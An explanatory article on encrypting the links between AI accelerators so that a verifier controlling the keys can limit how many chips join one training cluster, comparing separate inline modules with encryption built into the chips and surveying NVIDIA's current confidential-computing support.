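# Inline encryption of accelerator links as a limit on the size of AI training clusters

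## How accelerators are joined into clusters, and where a key could be required

Inline encryption of accelerator links is a proposed way to limit how many AI chips can work together on one computation. Companies train large AI models on thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs), which exchange intermediate results over very fast links throughout the run. Under the proposal, hardware would encrypt whatever leaves an accelerator, and a verification module would control the keys. Accelerators without a common key could still run, but they could not read each other's data and so could not work together on one computation.

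The main intended use is in international agreements on AI. A state could keep and use its accelerators, while a rival gained some assurance that nobody had joined them into a cluster larger than the agreement allowed. Researchers disagree about whether to encrypt the traffic in a separate device on the data path or inside the accelerator. Others would leave the traffic unencrypted and monitor the links or cap their speed.

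### Why one model needs many accelerators

Memory is one reason to join accelerators together. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and the usual training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each one: the parameter itself, its latest correction, and some running averages used to set the next correction. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 16 terabytes. An accelerator of the Rubin generation has up to 288 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA in *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (2026), so it takes at least 56 of them just to hold the model.

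The bigger reason for joining accelerators is time. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100, the accelerator NVIDIA launched in 2022, sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so one H100 would need almost 8,000 years for a run of that size. A hundred thousand would need about a month. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the typical frontier developer has more than 100,000 H100s.

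Engineers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and works on a different share of the training data. In tensor parallelism, several accelerators split the large matrices inside each layer and have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Many recent models also contain "experts", sub-networks that sit on different accelerators, and each piece of text has to reach the right ones. All of these methods depend on collective operations, in which many accelerators combine or exchange data.

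Summing gradients is the standard example. A gradient holds one number per parameter, which shows how much a small increase in that parameter would raise or lower the model's error. Suppose four accelerators each process a quarter of a batch of text and compute 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 for one parameter. The sum is 0.6 and the average is 0.15. All four must make the same correction, based on 0.15, or their copies of the model will diverge. So each accelerator needs the total for every parameter at every step of a run that may have hundreds of thousands of steps.

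The name for this operation is all-reduce. In a common version the four accelerators form a ring and cut their gradients into four chunks. Each passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After three rounds every accelerator holds one chunk that is fully summed. Three further rounds carry the finished chunks round the ring until everyone has all four. Each accelerator has by then sent six chunks, or one and a half times the size of the gradient. With *n* accelerators the figure is 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the gradient, which for large *n* is close to twice its size. (Some switches can do part of the adding themselves, an arrangement known as in-switch reduction, but only if they can read the data.)

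### Three kinds of link

The fastest connection is the scale-up link, which joins accelerators within a server or a rack. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, provides 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth on the H100, according to American Affairs. NVIDIA lists 1,800 gigabytes per second for the next generation, Blackwell, and 3,600 for Rubin. In a Rubin rack, NVLink switches connect 72 accelerators so that each can reach any other at the same speed, and the rack appears to software as one large accelerator.

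PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside most computers, joins an accelerator to the host processor and to other devices in the server. NVIDIA lists it at 256 gigabytes per second for both Blackwell and Rubin. The H100 uses the previous version of the standard, at half that speed.

Beyond the rack, traffic goes through network cards onto the scale-out network, which is Ethernet or InfiniBand. H100 systems usually had 400 gigabits per second of network capacity for each accelerator. This rises to up to 800 gigabits in Blackwell systems and 1.6 terabits in Rubin systems.

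Vendors quote network speeds in bits and chip-link speeds in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a card rated at 800 gigabits (Gb) per second moves 100 gigabytes (GB) per second. Vendors also tend to add both directions together for NVLink and PCIe, but rate network cards in one direction. An H100 with "900 GB/s" of NVLink can send 450 GB/s and receive 450 GB/s at the same time. The speeds per accelerator below are converted to gigabytes per second in one direction.

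| Link | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVLink (scale-up) | 450 | 900 | 1,800 |
| PCIe | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Network cards (scale-out) | 50 | 100 | 200 |

NVLink has been nine times as fast as the network in all three generations, and training software is designed around that gap. Tensor parallelism stays on NVLink because it exchanges data within every layer, while data parallelism can use the slower network because it sums gradients only once per step.

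Requiring a key at the network cards would mean encrypting only a ninth as much traffic as on NVLink, but it would leave accelerators within a scale-up domain free to communicate without a key. That domain held eight accelerators in a standard H100 server and holds 72 in a Rubin rack, so a rule that exempted any group connected by NVLink would have let the unsupervised group grow ninefold in a few years without an amendment. Requiring a key on NVLink avoids this, but it means encrypting 1,800 gigabytes per second in each direction for every accelerator. If only NVLink required a key, data could still leave over PCIe through the host processor.

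### The owner and the verifier

Here the aim is to constrain the owner of the machines, whereas in most discussions of computer security the owner is the party to protect. The owner keeps the accelerators in its own building, with its own staff, electricity and tools. The verifier, which might be another government or an international inspectorate, wants assurance that no large cluster forms there without permission, but it cannot watch the racks continuously.

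Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain why compliance is harder to check between states than within one. A domestic regulator could rely on cloud companies as intermediaries, since they already know a good deal about what their customers run. An international agreement may have no intermediary that all the parties would trust with that much insight into their AI programmes. The checking therefore has to happen in hardware that all the parties can audit and that reports on compliance without revealing how the owner builds its models.

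How well the hardware must resist tampering depends on what the owner is promising. For a statement about the past ("these accelerators did not take part in a large run"), Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that tampering leaves traces, so that an owner who interfered with many devices could not hide it. A promise about the future requires stronger protection, because an owner who has decided to break the agreement openly will not care about traces. For that case, they want a secure enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can extract its keys or bypass its checks. A limit on cluster size is mostly a promise about the future, because its value lies in still holding when the owner no longer wants to comply.

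The same paper also estimates roughly how much extra cost owners would accept, at 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with high-level backing. It presents these figures as a guess, but they are still a useful benchmark because encryption at these speeds takes silicon, power and time.

### From a fixed set to links that need keys

The idea of restricting connections instead of chips came out of export control. In October 2023 the US government tightened its limits on selling advanced accelerators to China and several other countries. At the end of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public, among other questions, whether a technical mechanism could make a restricted accelerator safe to sell. Its example was a product containing up to 256 accelerators that communicate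 freely with each other, but whose traffic with anything outside is limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key held in its own tamperproof component.

If an owner trains the trillion-parameter model on two such sets by data parallelism, with one copy on each, each set must send its gradient to the other at every step. At two bytes per parameter, that gradient is 2,000 gigabytes. Under the limit of 1 gigabyte per second, each exchange takes 33 minutes, and a run of 100,000 steps would spend more than six years on exchanges. Without the limit, 256 Rubin accelerators have a combined network capacity of 51,200 gigabytes per second, and each exchange takes about 0.04 seconds. A cap in one direction is enough, because a set that can receive gradients but cannot send them contributes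 nothing to the common model.

A limit of 1 gigabyte per second would hardly affect ordinary use. A model answering questions takes in and puts out text at a few bytes per word, so 1 gigabyte per second is enough for hundreds of millions of words each second. However, the arithmetic for training assumes that the two sets synchronise at every step, and some training methods synchronise far less often.

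In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues whose subtitle repeats the heading of the Bureau's question. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, credit the paper with the concept of the "fixed set", although the Bureau had already described much the same thing without the name. In their account, the manufacturer assembles accelerators into a pod, and each accelerator is authorised in advance to connect at high speed only with the others in that pod. A root of trust, a small protected component on which the other security checks depend, verifies the connections. The accelerators check for changes such as altered firmware or an additional chip, and shut down if they find any. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a later policy proposal, lists the sale of chips in fixed sets with bandwidth bottlenecks among its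 options.

The weakness of a limit set in the factory is that it cannot be changed later. Accelerators in large clusters fail regularly, and a pod that accepts only its original members shrinks with every failure unless there is a secure way to admit replacements. An exporter who wants no involvement after the sale may be able to accept a fixed limit. But the parties to a treaty might agree on 256 accelerators this year and 1,000 the next, or permit one large run for a purpose they both approve of, and a fixed limit allows neither.

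O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe a second approach, an adjustable cap. Each accelerator has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other before exchanging data with it. It will exchange data with only a limited number of others, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can raise that limit. This solves the flexibility problem, but no single component has reliable information about the whole cluster. A host processor has information about its own server, and network cards and switches register only the devices directly attached to them. Management software has information about the whole cluster, but the owner controls it, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it could enforce restrictions without leaving easy ways around them.

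O'Gara and colleagues suggest encryption as the answer. If high-performance accelerators encrypt all their outbound traffic, whoever hands out the keys can limit how many of them connect, and no component needs a map of the cluster. They trace the idea to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which proposed additions to accelerators that would let owners make checkable promises about how they use the hardware.

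Checking identities is not enough, because a check establishes only which device was at the other end of the cable when it took place. If the data afterwards travels unencrypted, the owner can let two authorised accelerators authenticate each other and then divert the cable to a third. Encryption extends the check to every packet, since a device without the key cannot use what it receives or send anything the others will accept. O'Gara and colleagues mention occasional authentication challenges at random times as a fallback in case manufacturers never add the encryption hardware, but they expect this to be less secure.

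Requiring keys for links would be a good deal less demanding on owners than requiring licences for chips, which other writers were proposing at the same time. A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed tying a chip's operation to a licence that the authorities renew periodically. A chip would stop working altogether if its licence lapsed, whereas an accelerator without link keys would still be useful for small models and research.

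### What the cipher does

The usual candidate for encrypting accelerator links is AES-GCM, the standard method for hiding data and detecting changes to it in one operation. The H100 already contains circuits for it, which encrypt PCIe traffic.

AES-GCM is built on AES, which uses a secret key to turn a 128-bit block into another 128 bits that look random to anyone without the key. The sender picks a nonce, normally a 96-bit number used for only one message, and appends a 32-bit counter to it. The sender then runs AES on this combined block, rather than on the message, with the counter at 2, then 3, and so on. The outputs, joined in order, form the keystream, a run of random-looking bits as long as the message.

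The sender then flips each message bit where the keystream has a 1. If the message is 1011 and the keystream is 0110, the result is 1101. The receiver has the key and gets the nonce with the packet, so it can produce the same keystream and flip the same bits back. Hardware can compute many blocks of keystream at once because no block depends on the one before, which is a large part of why the method suits fast links.

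Hiding the data does not protect it from alteration, because flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. So the sender also computes a 128-bit authentication tag. It derives a secret number *H* from the key and starts a running total at zero. For each encrypted block, it adds the block to the total and multiplies the result by *H*, using a special arithmetic that keeps every result at 128 bits. It does the same with a final block that records the length. The sender then masks the total with one more piece of AES output, made from the nonce with the counter at 1, and attaches the result to the packet as the tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the tags differ.

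These protections fail if a nonce ever repeats under the same key. Two messages encrypted with the same nonce share a keystream, and combining the encrypted messages cancels it, leaving the two originals combined with each other. The damage is worse than usual here because the owner of the accelerators can choose what they send. An owner who knows one of the messages can recover the keystream and decrypt the other. The two tags also share a mask, which cancels in the same way and leaves an equation in *H* that the owner can solve. The owner can then take any packet with known contents, replace them and attach a valid tag. Traffic from an unauthorised accelerator could then enter a link for which it has no key.

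At these speeds, picking nonces at random does not reliably prevent repeats. NIST, the US standards agency, allows about 4.3 billion messages per key when nonces are random, to keep the chance of a repeat negligible. A Rubin accelerator sending its NVLink traffic in 4-kilobyte packets would reach that limit in ten seconds. The sender must instead use a counter to give each packet the next number in sequence, and the count must persist whatever the owner does to the machine. If cutting the power resets the counter to zero but leaves the key unchanged, the owner can repeat nonces at will. The simplest defence is to create a new session key, a temporary secret for one job and one group of devices, after every restart.

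Session keys also make a limit on the number of accelerators enforceable. If the agreed limit is 256, the verification module issues one session key to accelerators 1 to 256 and a different one to accelerators 257 to 512. The owner can run a cable between the two groups, but every packet that crosses it will fail the tag check on arrival. This works only under two conditions. First, no accelerator may have keys for both groups at once, or it could take in the gradient sum from one and pass it to the other. Second, the owner must not be able to connect anything else on the plaintext side, which is the wiring between the accelerator and the point where its data is encrypted, because a connection there needs no key. Encryption normally protects two ends that both want secrecy, but this owner would be glad to have its own data unencrypted.

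## The case for a separate module on the data path

Petrie and Aarne propose encrypting the links between accelerators with a separate inline module, which they call an interlock. All data entering or leaving an accelerator passes through the interlock, which encrypts outgoing data and decrypts incoming data. A small general-purpose processor inside it selects the keys. A secure enclosure surrounds the interlock and the accelerator because the wiring between them carries unencrypted data.

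Petrie and Aarne want the module to do more than limit cluster size. It could, for example, count the arithmetic operations that went into a model or confirm that developers ran certain tests. For these uses they want a processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, which can recheck a sample of the accelerator's work. Limiting cluster size requires much less, only a cipher that runs at line rate and control over who receives the keys.

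A separate module can enforce the limit because it sits on the data path. A monitoring device in a spare slot could read an accelerator's memory, but it could not stop a packet, and the owner might feed it false readings. Watching one accelerator would also reveal little about the size of a training run. An accelerator in a run of 100,000 does the same matrix multiplications as one working alone, but sends its results to different places.

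### Why keep the module apart from the accelerator

Accelerator makers keep their circuits secret, and a rival state has little reason to trust a security feature built into those circuits. A module outside the chip only has to handle what crosses the chip's boundary, so Petrie and Aarne can treat the accelerator as a black box, and its maker has less to disclose. As long as every wire out of the accelerator runs through the module, the limit holds whatever the accelerator computes.

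A separate module is also easier to inspect. Petrie and colleagues argued in 2024 that outsiders would find a separate chip easier to audit and trust than a processor inside a closed accelerator, especially if they could not observe the design process. The module's designers could publish its full design, since it would contain no trade secrets about AI arithmetic. Inspectors could then pick finished modules at random, scan them and compare them with the published design.

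Petrie and Aarne suggest two further precautions. One is to run the control logic on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, because its regular structure may make hidden changes easier to spot. The other is to fit three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result, so that no single manufacturer could secretly control the module. The processors could come one each from the United States, China and a third country. Petrie and Aarne concede that each extra processor adds another component that somebody might use for sabotage.

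An agreement would have to cover accelerators from NVIDIA and from competitors such as AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei. Security hardware built into an accelerator has to go through each company's design process, whereas one separate module could serve several makes with limited changes.

Petrie and Aarne also expect a module to arrive sooner than security hardware built into new chips. By their rough estimate, chip makers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and older accelerators would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A module that technicians can fit to existing accelerators could be in use within two to four years if integration is straightforward.

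However, an accelerator still works fully without its module. Petrie and colleagues call this a major potential downside, since someone could divert chips from the supply chain before anyone attaches the modules. An owner might also try to detach a module later, so the design relies heavily on the enclosure. To prevent diversion, they propose pairing the two parts cryptographically so that the accelerator will not run without its own module. But only the chip maker can build that into the accelerator, so the design would lose some of the independence that makes it attractive.

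### How a cluster gets its keys

Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol for forming an encrypted cluster. Each module has a permanent pair of keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with a module's public key, but only that module can decrypt it, using the private key. This kind of cryptography is far too slow for gradients, so the modules use it only to exchange session keys, and AES-GCM encrypts the traffic itself. The protocol has seven steps:

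1. The owner declares a network graph, which lists the devices that will take part, each with a unique identifier, and shows which may send data to which.
2. Each module reads the graph and makes a list of the devices to which it has to send.
3. The module obtains the public keys of those devices. In one version, it asks an outside governance system for permission, and the system replies with an approval certificate and the keys. The approval can include limits on bandwidth or time. In the other version, the module finds the keys in a table stored on the device and asks nobody.
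4. The module generates a random session key and loads it into the cipher engine for outgoing data.
5. It encrypts this session key with the public key of each approved recipient in turn, and sends each recipient its copy.
6. The recipients decrypt the session keys they have received. They can also check that the senders have approval.
7. Each recipient loads the approved session keys into the cipher engine for incoming data.

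Every sender thus has one session key for all its recipients. AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators, and with a separate key for each pair a module would have to encrypt the same gradient again for every recipient. (The drawback is that a thief who extracts the key from one recipient can read everything that sender transmits.)

The choice in step 3 determines who enforces the limit. With outside approval, the governance system reviews every proposed cluster and can refuse any that is too large. If the module uses a local table instead, Petrie and Aarne expect that the manufacturer would normally supply it. For rival states, they suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that third parties can compare them. A table of keys does not limit anything by itself, so the module's firmware would have to do the counting.

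Petrie and colleagues sketched such a rule in 2024. By default, a device communicates with others only at very low bandwidth. When the owner asks a set of devices to form a cluster, the devices confirm with each other that they have the same list of members and that their combined computing speed is below a threshold. They can communicate at full speed only after this check, and only among themselves. The shared list keeps a device from joining two groups at once.

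The protocol can also show that a cluster is as large as it should be. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a data centre operator who wants to prove that all the devices bought for a site are still networked together there and that none has been diverted.

### Sixty-four devices and a sixty-fifth

Suppose an agreement allows 64 accelerators to work together, and the owner declares a graph in which each device may send to all the others. That makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 connections, counting each direction separately. Once the governance system approves the list, each module generates a session key and sends an encrypted copy to each of the other 63. At about a kilobyte each, the 4,032 copies total about 4 megabytes, a trivial amount next to the training traffic. Each module ends up with 64 session keys, its own and those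 of the 63 senders.

The owner now asks to add device 65, and the governance system rejects the request. No module sends device 65 a session key or loads one from it. The owner connects the device anyway and configures a network switch to copy all the cluster's traffic to it.

Device 65 can read the addresses on the packets, because the switches need them for routing. It can therefore record which devices communicate, how much they send and when, all of which the owner already knew. It can also read the public keys and store any traffic that passes, including the 4,032 encrypted copies of session keys. But decrypting each copy requires a private key held inside one of the 64 modules, so the gradients and parameters in the packets still look like random bits to device 65. Without the current state of the model, it cannot do any useful work.

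Sending data does not work either. If device 65 creates a packet with device 7's address, the authentication tag will be wrong and the recipient will discard the packet. If it resends a genuine packet recorded earlier, the tag will be right but the packet number will be old, so a module that tracks packet numbers will discard it.

In a subtler attack, device 65 could generate its own session key, encrypt it with device 7's public key, which is not secret, and present itself as a new sender. Device 7's module could decrypt the session key, and only the approval check in step 6 would prevent the module from accepting device 65's traffic. Petrie and Aarne describe this check as optional, but a limit on cluster size would not work without it.

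Device 65 is still a working accelerator. It can run alone or join a different approved group, and under the 2024 rule it can exchange data with the 64 at low bandwidth. Petrie and colleagues add that the bandwidth limit might apply to an average over several days, so that owners can quickly load data when a job starts and remove the results when it ends. They would also let backups leave at full speed, provided that only the same cluster can decrypt them, so device 65 could store a complete backup of the model without being able to read it.

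If device 12 breaks down, the owner can request a new certificate that lists device 65 in its place, and the modules generate fresh session keys. A group fixed at the factory doesn't allow such replacements, and large clusters would need them often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or between eight and nine a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. If the governance system took hours to approve a replacement, an expensive cluster could sit idle for much of the day. Approving spares in advance would help, but the owner could use the spares as extra devices, so they would have to count towards the limit.

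If every device may send to every other, the number of encrypted copies grows with the square of the cluster size, reaching ten billion for 100,000 devices. Real jobs usually need fewer connections. In ring all-reduce, for example, each device sends only to its neighbour, so 64 devices need 64 copies. Petrie and Aarne note that the public-key work may become significant in very large clusters with direct all-to-all communication, and that approval through a central service would reduce it.

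For modules that are too slow to encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne propose a scheme that takes less computation. The data travels unencrypted, and every transmission carries what looks like an authentication tag, but only some of the tags are real. Sender and receiver share a secret random seed that determines which ones, and the receiver checks an even smaller share. The 2,000-gigabyte gradient of a trillion-parameter model fills about 500 million packets of 4 kilobytes, so if the receiver checked one packet in a thousand, an unauthorised device that tried to contribute a gradient would face about 500,000 checks. The device could read all the traffic but add nothing to the common model. This looks more adequate for limiting cluster size than for protecting secrets. But Petrie and Aarne warn that guarantees based on partial checks are much harder to reason about and to make robust.

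### Where the module can go

An accelerator uses NVLink to reach the rest of its scale-up domain, and PCIe to reach the host processor and, through the network card, the rest of the data centre. If the accelerator is treated as a black box, each link needs its own module, or one module must cover them all. The possible placements differ in which links they cover and how much help they require from the chip maker.

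| Placement | Links covered | Help needed from the chip maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chiplet beside the accelerator | All, if the package routes them through it | A new package design |
| Device on the board or in the cable | Whichever links it interrupts, NVLink included | For NVLink, its data format and signalling |
| Controller in front of the accelerator's PCIe connection | PCIe | Little or none |
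| Network card | Scale-out network | Little or none |
| Switch | Whatever crosses that switch | For NVLink switches, the same as for NVLink |

A chiplet is a small, separate piece of silicon in the same package as the accelerator. It offers the best coverage and leaves very little wiring that carries plaintext. But space next to the accelerator is scarce, because the memory also has to be there to keep delays short. Petrie and Aarne also mention putting the module into the memory itself. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, more than three times its NVLink bandwidth, so a module there would have to handle the most traffic of any placement.

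A module is easier to add farther from the accelerator, but more of the path between them is then unprotected. In the extreme case, a module in a switch can supervise dozens of accelerators, but all the cables leading to the switch carry plaintext, and the owner could connect two accelerators directly. Petrie and Aarne include switches in their protocol for a different reason. A switch that performs in-switch reduction has to decrypt the data, sum it and encrypt the result, so it needs keys and its own trusted module.

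The wiring of current racks leaves little room for a device between the accelerator and the NVLink switch. In a Blackwell rack, NVLink runs from the accelerator trays to separate switch trays over a copper backplane, a fixed assembly of cables at the back of the rack that the trays plug into. Each pair of wires carries 200 gigabits per second, so an accelerator needs 36 pairs in each direction to reach 900 gigabytes per second, and 72 accelerators need 5,184 pairs across both directions. Copper carries signals at this speed for only a metre or two. An inline module would have to receive each signal, encrypt or decrypt the data and retransmit it, which takes power and cooling that a passive backplane does not provide. The module could go on the accelerator tray just before the connector, where space is tight, or in the switch tray, which would leave data unencrypted across the whole backplane.

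Optical links are easier to fit with a module at present. Most have a pluggable transceiver at each end, a part the size of a finger that converts electrical signals into light. Technicians can swap transceivers by hand, so a transceiver with a built-in cipher would be a convenient form for a module. But chip makers have begun to move the conversion into the chip's package, and NVIDIA has announced network switches that work this way. If accelerators follow, their data will leave the package as light. A module outside the package would then have to convert every signal to electricity and back, which would take extra power and parts. The alternative would be to put the cipher inside the package, which the chip maker controls. The case for a module that third parties can add therefore weakens as this trend continues.

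### Why Petrie and Aarne favour the network card

Petrie and Aarne regard the network card as the most promising component for third parties to modify. It is already on the main data path between servers, so nobody has to make room for a new device, and it is a replaceable part with standard interfaces. Amazon, for example, fits cards of its own design in its Blackwell racks, although NVIDIA makes cards for the same purpose.

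Much of the necessary hardware also exists. Petrie and Aarne point to NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, a network card that handles up to 800 gigabits per second and contains both encryption circuits and programmable processors. A network card can also read the accelerator's memory directly, which would help with the more ambitious checks. Cloud companies already rely on these cards for security. Amazon's Nitro system uses them to keep customers' virtual machines apart, on the principle that the card is simpler than the host processor and therefore harder to attack.

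The network also requires much lower encryption speeds than NVLink. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take roughly 3 percent of its computing power, and the network carries only a ninth as much traffic.

The network card cannot limit the number of accelerators within a rack. The 64-device limit in the example could not be enforced in a rack where NVLink joins 72 accelerators. The agreement would have to count racks, so a limit of 256 accelerators would in practice mean three racks, or 216 accelerators. This coarseness may not matter much for very large training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 72 H100s about 110 years, and 72 accelerators ten times as fast would still need 11 years. The greater danger is that manufacturers keep enlarging the scale-up domain.

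Replacing the card also requires cooperation, though from different companies. The largest cloud operators already have their own methods for configuring clusters, and in some cases their own hardware for managing and encrypting the network. Petrie and Aarne think these operators could probably switch to a verifiable version, but at a cost. Parts that matter less for performance, such as the module that manages a server's power and maintenance, would be easier to replace. But that module is not on the data path, so the owner could more easily deceive it, and it could not encrypt the traffic between accelerators.

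Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. The first project is a tamper-evident enclosure. Work on the network card would begin with two to four person-years assessing whether existing cards are secure and open enough to reuse. Designing an open processor that card makers could build into future products would take another 10 to 40 person-years. They would like the card to encrypt 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second, and the higher figure matches the network capacity of a Rubin accelerator. If the network card turned out to be the wrong place for the processor, the same design could move to a chiplet or another component.

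### A working controller on PCIe

Researchers have built controllers that guard unmodified accelerators from outside, though for a different purpose. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, put a security controller and several accelerators behind PCIe switches. The controller could take an accelerator away from the host computer for a confidential job and return it afterwards. In their partial prototype, throughput fell on average by 12.34 percent for neural network inference and 9.87 percent for training.

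A more recent system, *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), comes much closer to an interlock. It places a controller directly between an accelerator and the server's PCIe bus to protect cloud customers' data from the cloud company. The controller decrypts data for older accelerators that cannot do so themselves. Without it, a customer who rents one of these accelerators has to trust the company's software and staff not to look at the data on its way there.

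The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine on the host processor, where a small piece of added software encrypts the data before it enters the PCIe bus. The controller compares each arriving packet's header with tables of rules and drops packets from unauthorised senders. It decrypts packets that carry sensitive data and checks that nobody has altered them. It checks commands to the accelerator for alterations but does not decrypt them, and it lets harmless messages such as interrupts straight through. The data then travels unencrypted over a short internal link to the accelerator, and results return the same way in reverse. A sealed chassis with pressure and temperature sensors protects the controller, the accelerator and the link between them.

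Wang and colleagues built the controller on an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA and tested it with five accelerators from three companies: three NVIDIA GPUs of different classes, a Tenstorrent N150d and an Enflame S60. None needed changes to its hardware, drivers or programs. This is good evidence that a separate module can treat the accelerator as a black box and that one design can serve several makes. It was possible because all five accelerators communicate over PCIe, which uses the same packet format for every manufacturer's devices.

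In tests on an A100, NVIDIA's predecessor to the H100, the controller added between 0.05 and 5.67 percent to the time a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took to answer. The wait for the first word rose by 6.13 percent in one setting. Across the five accelerators, the slowdown ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 percent. These slowdowns were small largely because of careful engineering. An earlier version, in which the host and the controller exchanged a message for every small transfer, took roughly nine times as long to answer.

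These figures are a poor guide to the overhead of encrypting a training cluster. During inference, the model stays in the accelerator's memory and only short texts and commands cross the PCIe bus, so there is little to encrypt. In training, the links between accelerators carry large volumes of gradient data at every step. The fastest PCIe connection in the tests moves about 32 gigabytes per second in each direction, while a Rubin accelerator's NVLink moves 1,800, or 56 times as much. Even at the lower speed, the circuits that handle and encrypt packets took up 80 percent of the controller's logic.

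The ccAI controller would also need a different arrangement of keys. It shares them with the customer's virtual machine, which is reasonable when the customer wants secrecy. Under a cluster limit, however, the owner would run that virtual machine and could pass the keys to anyone. Each encrypted connection would instead have to run between two controllers, and the verifier would decide which controllers may exchange keys. ccAI already lets a remote customer confirm which firmware the controller is running and whether the chassis is intact, and a verifier could use the same function to check both.

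Each controller in the prototype serves a single accelerator, though Wang and colleagues describe how one could serve several. They write that their design could also work with connections other than PCIe, such as the SXM sockets that hold NVIDIA's H100s in large servers, if the connection sends data in packets with readable headers and the format is open. An industry consortium maintains the PCIe standard, but NVLink belongs to NVIDIA. An outside developer could therefore build a module for PCIe or the network without the chip maker's help, but would need NVIDIA's cooperation to build one for NVLink, which carries most of the traffic.

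## The case for encryption inside the accelerator, with keys released from outside

A chip maker willing to help with an inline module for NVLink could instead put the cipher inside the accelerator, so that no wire outside the chip's package carries plaintext. O'Gara and colleagues propose this form of encryption.

The proposal is only a few paragraphs long and does not specify a protocol. Much of the argument is that chip makers have commercial reasons to build the hardware anyway. Encrypted links stop a thief from copying a model's parameters by tapping the cables. Encrypted links are probably also necessary for multi-accelerator confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and programs from the company that runs the machines. The NVLink ports would need the same cipher circuits that the H100 had for PCIe before a customer could safely spread a confidential job over several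 accelerators. If chip makers add those circuits for their customers, a limit on cluster size would mostly require new rules for the keys and little new circuitry.

If the cipher covered only NVLink, the owner could send data out over PCIe instead. O'Gara and colleagues expect that sending data this way would slow training down, and suggest that chip makers could discourage it further by lengthening PCIe delays. But the PCIe route is fast for data parallelism. If the 72 accelerators in a Rubin rack each send an equal share of a trillion-parameter model's 2,000-gigabyte gradient over PCIe, the whole gradient can leave the rack in about 0.2 seconds.

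They also describe an attack that needs only a few compromised accelerators. The owner splits the training data between two authorised clusters, breaks the protection on one accelerator in each, and uses those two to pass averaged gradients between the clusters. A single Rubin accelerator could send the whole gradient over its share of the network in ten seconds. Breaking one accelerator per cluster may therefore be enough, whereas the owner would have to break every accelerator under a scheme that licensed each one separately.

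### What the chip's package protects

Because the wiring outside the package carries no plaintext, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, or the memory next to the processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, describes such attacks as difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

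That is reassuring for a cloud customer, because an attacker who ruins the accelerator holding the customer's data loses the data. But a state that owns thousands of accelerators can ruin dozens while it learns how to open them, and the bridge attack requires only a few successes. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its confidential computing is meant to resist, so a treaty would need stronger protection than NVIDIA's customers get now.

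Every accelerator would be made with its cipher built in, so there would be no separate module to omit or detach. Optical conversion inside the package would not matter either, because the data would be encrypted before conversion.

### What NVIDIA's accelerators already encrypt

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for accelerators with the H100. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host processor keeps encrypted, and data sent to the accelerator over PCIe is also encrypted. For jobs on several accelerators, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight accelerators in a server to one virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that NVLink traffic stays unencrypted in this mode. When NVIDIA announced the mode's general release, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve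 performance.

Blackwell has cipher circuits on NVLink. They run at or near line rate, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Software support came later. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed confidential computing on the B200, a Blackwell accelerator, for one accelerator at a time. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that servers with eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption.

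By mid-2026 NVIDIA offered inline encryption of accelerator links for groups of up to eight B200s or B300s, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Two researchers at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, reported that training models on eight B200s was 10 to 13 percent slower with the encryption on (Asad and Grunseid, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

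Blackwell racks with 72 accelerators use NVIDIA's Grace host processor, which does not support confidential computing. Its successor, Vera, does. NVIDIA sells the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single protected system. Its encryption covers NVLink between accelerators, PCIe, and the direct links between accelerators and host processors. NVIDIA lists the platform's chips as in full production.

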